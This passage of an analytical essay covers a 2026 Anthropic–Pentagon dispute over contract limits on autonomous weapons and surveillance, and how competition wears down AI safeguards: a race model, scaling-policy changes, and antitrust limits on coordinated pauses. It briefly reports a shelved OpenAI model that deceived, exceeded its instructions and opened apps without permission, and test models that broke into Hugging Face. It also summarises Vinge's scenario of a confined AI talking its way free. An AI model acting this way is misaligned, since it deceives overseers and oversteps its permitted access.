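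The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant it, because the court had reversed three major rulings that had favoured presidents since 2018. At the start of December, the Pentagon's label under the 2018 law was still valid, so it could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling still blocked the much broader bans, which covered other agencies and contractors' unrelated business.

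### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Canadian Lawyer, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI both accepted the Pentagon's demand. Hegseth's January instruction covered every new AI contract, so Google could not get the terms Anthropic wanted either unless he made an exception.

OpenAI's deal reportedly came with a "safety layer", which usually means software that screens a model's inputs and outputs and can block some of them. Amodei called this "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. A filter is stronger than Anthropic's contract terms in one respect, because it can stop a request when someone makes it. But a filter that blocked a lawful request would break a promise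 to allow any lawful use. Unless the contract adds other limits, the filter can only enforce the law as the Pentagon interprets it.

In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit. In the California case, 38 people who work on AI at major companies argued that the penalties would discourage experts from debating AI's potential for "catastrophic misuse". Someone could share this objection to how the government treated Anthropic and still think the Pentagon should get the terms it wants.

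### The June memorandum

NSPM-11, President Trump's June memorandum on buying AI faster and from several companies, also sets terms for suppliers that appear to be a response to the Anthropic dispute.

Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. An agency head can waive the rule for up to a year where national security requires it, but must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

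Nguyen and Horowitz give separate assessments of these terms in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, sees them as the strategy of a customer that can't build the product itself. The government offers large contracts, threatens to end them, and keeps several suppliers so that none becomes indispensable. He describes the first demand as a ban on "kill switches".

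A ban on kill switches is reasonable. No army would buy a radar that its manufacturer could turn off during an air raid, whatever the manufacturer's motives. But the ban wouldn't have settled the Anthropic dispute, because Anthropic had no kill switch.

The memorandum is less clear about limits that exist only in a contract. It also bars companies from having the capability to "prevent use" of a system, and an official could argue that a contract forbidding autonomous weapons gives a company that capability. The company could answer that it can't prevent use with a clause it has no means of enforcing. The memorandum doesn't define "pattern of conduct" either, so a company can't be sure how many times it can object before it loses its contracts.

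Losing a supplier also hurts the government. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, asks how the country benefits from depriving itself of one of the leading AI companies. Some agencies seem to have recognized this. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring, while the government was defending the label in court.

### Should elected officials decide?

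The government argues that voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and that nobody elected Amodei. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government at the D.C. Circuit. In a statement the institute published, its lawyer Joel Thayer said that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but can't become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

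The principle that private companies shouldn't set limits on lawful military operations is a good one. Suppose a supplier with large sales in China prohibited the use of its model in defending Taiwan. Most people who sympathise with Anthropic's exclusions would be appalled, yet in both cases a private company would be limiting a lawful military operation. Anthropic's exclusions look better because many people agree with them, but that isn't a reason to let companies make such decisions in general.

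The word "veto" also has some basis. Michael testified that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission for an exception to an exclusion. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but to a general planning for a crisis, it would mean having to get the company's permission in the middle of a battle.

But the principle supports hiring another supplier, not telling a boot manufacturer which payroll software to use. Lin said the Pentagon was free to switch suppliers, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so. A supplier that declines to sell a product for a particular purpose isn't commanding troops, since the Pentagon can still carry out the operation by other means.

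"Elected officials" also includes Congress, which had not decided either question. "Any lawful use" effectively means any use that the executive branch's own lawyers consider lawful, unless a court disagrees. Courts rarely get to rule, because few people sue over secret programmes. Nguyen thinks Congress should draw the line, rather than the company, the executive or the courts. Horowitz approves of making commanders accountable for their use of AI, but warns that this works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he sees little trust that this White House does.

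### Are the models too unreliable, and the law too old?

Anthropic's reliability argument is strongest where the company knows something that its military customer doesn't. Anthropic trained Claude and has seen it fail in ways that military officers have not. A limit based on that knowledge is like the maximum load a manufacturer prints on a ladder, which people don't regard as an attempt to control the building site.

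The comparison has limits. The Pentagon tests models before using them and knows far more than Anthropic about what a weapon has to do. It could agree that Claude is unreliable today and still not want a permanent ban in its contract. And if a later Claude made fewer mistakes than a trained crew, the reliability argument would support removing the ban, and anyone who still opposed autonomous weapons would need a moral reason.

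The argument about outdated law holds up better over time, as an example from surveillance shows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency lawfully holds location records, purchases and social media posts for a million Americans. If an analyst needs an hour to turn one person's records into a profile, profiling everyone would take 500 analysts a year. A thousand copies of a model that each need a minute per person would finish in 17 hours. A practical limit that protected people's privacy would disappear, even though the agency broke no law and collected nothing new. Legislators who wrote the rules when the job took 500 analysts a year had little reason to forbid it.

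Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which would be a reliability problem even in a lawful investigation.

The Pentagon said the exclusions were unnecessary because law or military policy already covered them. If that were completely true, accepting them would have changed almost nothing for the Pentagon. Its better reason for refusing is that a contract term gives the supplier a say in what the words mean. Officials and Anthropic could both oppose "mass surveillance" and still disagree about whether searching 10,000 people's records counts.

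One argument against Anthropic's position is that a contract is a poor way to fix the law. It binds only one supplier, the parties can renegotiate it in private, and it doesn't protect the million people in the example if the agency buys a different company's model.

### How much does "lawful" rule out?

The gap between the two positions is narrow in most areas of military work and wide in the two that Anthropic cared about.

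| Use of the model | Anthropic's terms | "Any lawful use" |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing foreign intelligence | Allowed | Allowed |
| Offensive hacking | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ranking targets for a person to approve | Allowed, by Amodei's account | Allowed |
| Choosing and attacking military targets with no person approving | Forbidden | Allowed, if the attack follows the law of war |
| Deliberately attacking civilians | Forbidden if autonomous; illegal in any case | Forbidden |
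| Profiling a million Americans from data the government lawfully holds | Forbidden, on a natural reading | Allowed, unless a particular law prohibits it |

For weapons, "lawful" excludes attacks on civilians and attacks that can't distinguish them from soldiers. These limits are important, but they don't settle whether a person has to approve an attack. The Pentagon's directive permits autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. A supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" therefore agrees in advance to whatever the next version allows.

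Trump's memorandum does forbid agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but this adds little to existing law. Cautious officials may be able to cite the ban, but it doesn't cover the profiling in the example, which is worrying because it might be legal. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

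### Control without restraint

In this dispute, the company wanted the limits and the government used its purchasing power to remove them. People who want the government to keep dangerous AI out of public hands often assume that it will be more careful with the technology than a company would. But giving the state control of AI doesn't ensure that the state will use it with restraint.

On 5 June Trump told agencies to make sure that no company could stop them from using its AI, and on 12 June his Commerce Department barred the public from using Anthropic's newest model. A supporter of state control could call these actions consistent, since the government was reserving a dangerous tool for trained and accountable people. That would help against criminals, but not against error or abuse by the state, which Anthropic's weak exclusions had offered a little protection against.

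One dispute with one administration can't show that governments are generally less careful than companies. The Pentagon has weapons reviews and military lawyers, which most AI companies lack, and a company can abandon its own limits at any time. Another president might have accepted the two exclusions or asked for more of them.

In 2026 a judge restrained the government from punishing Anthropic, but she could not make the Pentagon keep the exclusions in the company's contract. Congress could impose similar limits by law, and the Senate committee's draft rules on human supervision of weapons would be a start. Unlike the contract, a statute would still apply after the Pentagon changed suppliers.

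## Does competition wear these controls down?

Competition weakens some controls on AI much more than others. A safeguard is most at risk when it slows down a company or army but mainly protects other people. Customers and commanders want some controls for their own benefit, and a competitor that drops those controls may lose business or battles.

### Vinge's argument

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that competition would defeat any attempt to hold AI back. He expected machines more intelligent than people to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and thought progress would continue even if every government were terrified of it. He argued that advances in automation give their owners an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

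He was just as doubtful about building safety rules into the machine. Rules strict enough to make it safe would also make it less capable than an unrestricted version, so people would compete to build the unrestricted one.

He didn't trust confinement either. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its guards. If a guard takes ten seconds to answer a question, the prisoner has the equivalent of nearly four months to plan what to say next. Sooner or later, some of its helpful advice would also set it free. A guard who approved each piece of advice would make the final decision, but would have little chance of understanding what they were approving.

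Vinge's claim about bans is too strong as a general rule. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, and armies have not raced to build them. But the Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and secretly ran an enormous programme. Whether a ban works seems to depend on how much a state would gain by cheating and how easily others could catch it. The gains from cheating on an AI ban would be large, since AI is useful for almost everything.

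### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and three quantities matter:

- Capability, *c*, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Safety, *s*, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Each team chooses its own.
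- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.1, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, the follower can overtake it by cutting safety to just under 0.2. That gives the follower almost a 20% chance of success, worth just under 0.2. Staying behind is worth only 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15. The follower therefore has a reason to take that risk, and the leader has to cut its safety level to stay ahead.

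The leader can stop cutting at 0.2. To overtake it now, the follower would have to go just below 0.1, which is worth 0.1. Staying behind is also worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the follower gains nothing by gambling. For any lead Δ, the leader's safety settles where overtaking and staying behind are worth the same:

s − Δ = s(1 − e), so s = Δ / e

(The maximum is still 1.) In the example, the leader wins and then has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. With a lead of 0.5, it could have taken every precaution.

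The next table uses the paper's formulas with enmity set to 0.5 and μ set to 1, so teams can differ as much in capability as in safety.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely because they shrink the winner's lead. With these settings, the best of two teams leads by 0.33 on average, and the best of five by 0.17. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than cutting corners, because then only weak teams cut corners, and they rarely win against many rivals.

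Information also does harm. A team that doesn't know how it compares with its rivals can't tell whether a small cut in safety would put it in front, and the cut would make a win it might have had anyway less safe. Once two teams can see that they are nearly level, the cut looks worthwhile. AI companies publish test scores when they release a model, so they are closer to the bottom row of the table than the top.

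Lower enmity helps. The two-team figure in the bottom row is 42% with enmity at 0.5, but it would be 67% with enmity at 1. Selling shares in an AGI company around the world, as Bostrom later proposed, would be one way to reduce enmity.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions that precautions always slow a team down and that whoever finishes first takes everything. Real companies release a model, lose the lead and try again a few months later. The second-best model still sells, and open-weight models follow within months. The smaller prize for coming first gives companies less reason to take risks. Another assumption is that teams understand the risk perfectly, but a real company that underestimates it might take fewer precautions than the formula predicts. The formula is still useful for showing the danger of a narrow lead over a distrusted rival, though the 80% figure is not a forecast.

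### What happened to the companies' promises?

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that later produced its targeting software. Google then promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, but it removed the promise in February 2025. In a blog post about the change, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, cited a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

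Competition is therefore Google's own explanation, but there were two competitions, one with China and another with American companies for Pentagon contracts. OpenAI had already dropped its blanket ban on military use in January 2024. A company would naturally prefer to talk about the competition with China. Some executives may also have changed their minds about defence work after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the timing fits all three explanations.

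Anthropic's change is better documented. Its 2023 policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each would require. As Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain, the company committed to pausing development if it could not keep risk at an acceptable level. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. (Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum the same day, but the policy concerned training and release rather than military use, so the Pentagon probably wasn't the cause.)

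Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in jasonmoon-dev, 2026). Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

But Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, and more powerful models were available by the time a slower laboratory trial was finished. It described the political climate as anti-regulatory. It also thought the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company, citing a RAND report that found protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Ambiguous tests and state hackers would be problems even for a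 company with no competitors.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, makes several of the company's commitments depend on its rivals:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, and no rival will have one soon | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Every rival at that level has strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
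| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A careless rival is level or close behind | No fixed commitment, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |

The race model predicts the most danger in the situation shown in the last row. Anthropic says this situation has not happened yet, so the company gave up the pledge because it expected a race.

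In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz appreciated the company's honesty and agreed with a description of it as having "stopped pretending" that it would pause alone. If he is right, the promise was already weak, and competition mostly exposed that.

OpenAI announced a narrower clause about rivals in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The clause lets OpenAI lower its own safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. The company must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

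This reasoning makes some sense for misuse. If a criminal can already get help from a careless company's model, refusing the same request does less good. The reasoning is much weaker for a system that might escape human control, because a second careless system adds another chance of escape. The clause is only a permission and doesn't show that OpenAI has weakened anything. The company was rewriting the whole framework in August 2026, and it is unclear whether the clause will survive.

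Competition has also spread safeguards. Within months of Anthropic's 2023 policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies, and several governments later required developers to publish such plans. Companies apparently didn't want to look less responsible than a competitor. That pressure can get a company to write a policy but is less likely to make it keep an expensive one.

### Jamming in Ukraine

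Many small attack drones in Ukraine rely on a radio link that carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Both armies jam these links. The signal also tends to fade as a drone drops behind trees and buildings near its target, so pilots often lose control just before the strike.

One solution is to let the pilot choose a target on the screen and have onboard software steer the rest of the way. Jamming can't stop the attack after that, but the pilot can't stop it either if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

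Competition is clearly a cause here. An army that loses most of its drones to jamming has an urgent reason to add the software, and its enemy then has a reason to do the same. The software also helps inexperienced pilots hit their targets, so competition isn't the only cause.

Jamming doesn't force armies to remove the pilot, though, because both sides also fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers can't affect. The cable can snag and limits the drone's range, but the pilot can keep watching and turn the drone away until the last second. So far, a person still picks the target, and on-board steering has mostly taken away the operator's chance to change their mind afterwards. A drone that can find its own targets, as Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's V2U can, is a much bigger step.

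### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is partly a response to the war in Ukraine. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that when Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, he said the war's lesson was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". The command would both buy and use drones, so that soldiers and engineers could change designs quickly. It still needs legislation from Congress, and a smaller team called Project Agincourt is preparing for it in the meantime.

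The official reason for the command is fear of falling behind other armies, which is believable. But the command is also meant to fix the Pentagon's slow purchasing, which would be worth fixing even without rivals. Drone makers also stand to gain. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's co-founder, was a guest at the speech and will help direct a separate Pentagon project on future warfare.

The announcement is weak evidence that humans are losing the final decision, because an army that buys a million drones could still put a pilot behind each one. But it would struggle to train that many pilots, and the shortage may do more than any policy to move operators from choosing targets to supervising.

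### A model that OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). By withholding the model, OpenAI gave up what people expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

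OpenAI shelved the model despite its competitors, so competitive pressure doesn't always override safety controls. But OpenAI lost less by shelving it than it might seem. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Customers also have little use for an agent that lies about its work and opens apps without permission, so shelving it may have been good for business as well as safety.

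OpenAI has also accepted delays and extra computing that customers never see. According to its account of how it developed Astra, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after its test models broke into Hugging Face. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

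These steps are better evidence of restraint, since a company racing as hard as it could would have spent that computing power on training. Still, they followed a public embarrassment, and another break-in could have led to lawsuits. A harder test would be whether a company restricts a model that customers love and that endangers only outsiders. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview comes closer to that test.

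Commanders also have selfish reasons to keep control of their drones. They may need to call off an attack because a ceasefire has begun or their own troops have moved. Drones that ignore such orders help the enemy, so competition gives commanders a reason to reject them.

But a weapon can obey every such order without waiting for anyone to approve its targets.

### Rivals who say they want to slow down

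In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking for help in slowing automated AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would rather both slow down than both race. The article also describes obstacles to a slowdown, including a stock market with roughly 40% of its value tied to AI.

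Chief executives joined in on 12 September, when Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis said they agreed, as Isaac (2026) reported for The New York Times in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. All this took nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, accusing it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

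These calls are as consistent with a prisoner's dilemma as with the common view that competitive pressure is weakening. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would ask everyone to slow down and keep going until they did. OpenAI launched two models within about two weeks of the essay, and Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on sale in November.

Self-interest is another possible explanation. When Amodei asked in June for mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. A leader gains if everyone stops where they are, and a company that is behind can also gain if the leaders wait for it. The calls are therefore poor evidence of restraint, but they suggest that Vinge was too pessimistic about what limits rivals might accept if the same limits apply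 to all of them.

### The antitrust obstacle

Companies can't simply agree to slow down. American antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay better products looks a lot like a cartel limiting supply. After Anthropic suggested a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this law might prevent it.

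Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its rule against competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court, arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument because the law assumes that competition serves the public and leaves exceptions to Congress.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of an illegal agreement to slow AI development, according to the Associated Press. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

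Their caution is reasonable, since companies could describe almost any restriction on competition as a safety measure. The law also lets each company slow down alone, and all of them can lobby for a statute. Shared testing standards are probably safer legally than an agreement on release dates. In a policy statement, OpenAI promised to work on voluntary standards with other companies, with or without government support. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* goes further on pacing and combines joint action by the companies with government measures to change their incentives.

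### What could change the incentives?

A law that binds every company would avoid the antitrust problem and could make the race safer. Suppose the law required both teams in the worked example to keep a safety level of at least 0.8. The follower could no longer overtake by cutting its safety to 0.1. The leader, with its advantage of 0.1, could raise its safety to just under 0.9 and still win. The chance of disaster would fall from 80% to just over 10%.

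Real safety is harder to measure than *s*, and a law that relies on safety tests works only as well as those tests do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would turn the regulator into a tool of the companies. Political institutions are also slow to act, and *Policy on the AI Exponential*, another essay by Amodei, compares them to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-talking tree.

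Competition also puts pressure on governments. In 2026 American officials reportedly gave up a longer testing window after lobbying. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July petition, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. A national law would end a race between San Francisco companies but could leave the race with China unchanged.

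States would therefore need to check on each other. One precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites. For AI, inspectors could start with the largest data centres, but they would have to distinguish a forbidden training run from ordinary work on the same chips. Smaller runs will also become more dangerous as training gets cheaper.

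Knowing that a rival is obeying the rules should reduce the temptation to cheat, but under the race model, knowing that the rival is only slightly behind could increase it. Inspectors might do better to certify that a country has complied without revealing how capable its AI models are.

Liability changes the incentives differently, by making companies pay for harm to outsiders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skipping a safeguard earns a company an extra $50 million but adds a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $100 million. A company that has to pay for that damage loses an average of $50 million by skipping the safeguard, so skipping it makes financial sense only if falling behind a rival would cost more.

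However, a company worth $2 billion can't pay $10 billion, so its expected bill is at most $20 million and the shortcut becomes profitable again. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that might have to pay the rest would want to inspect the safeguards first. Neither liability nor insurance helps if the disaster is so large that no insurer could cover it.

Liability would be weakest as a check on military AI. American law generally bars claims arising from the armed forces' combat activities in wartime. Since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, it has also often protected contractors that build equipment to government-approved specifications. If an autonomous drone mistakes a bus for a tank, the passengers' families may have no claim against either the army that sent it or the company that built it.
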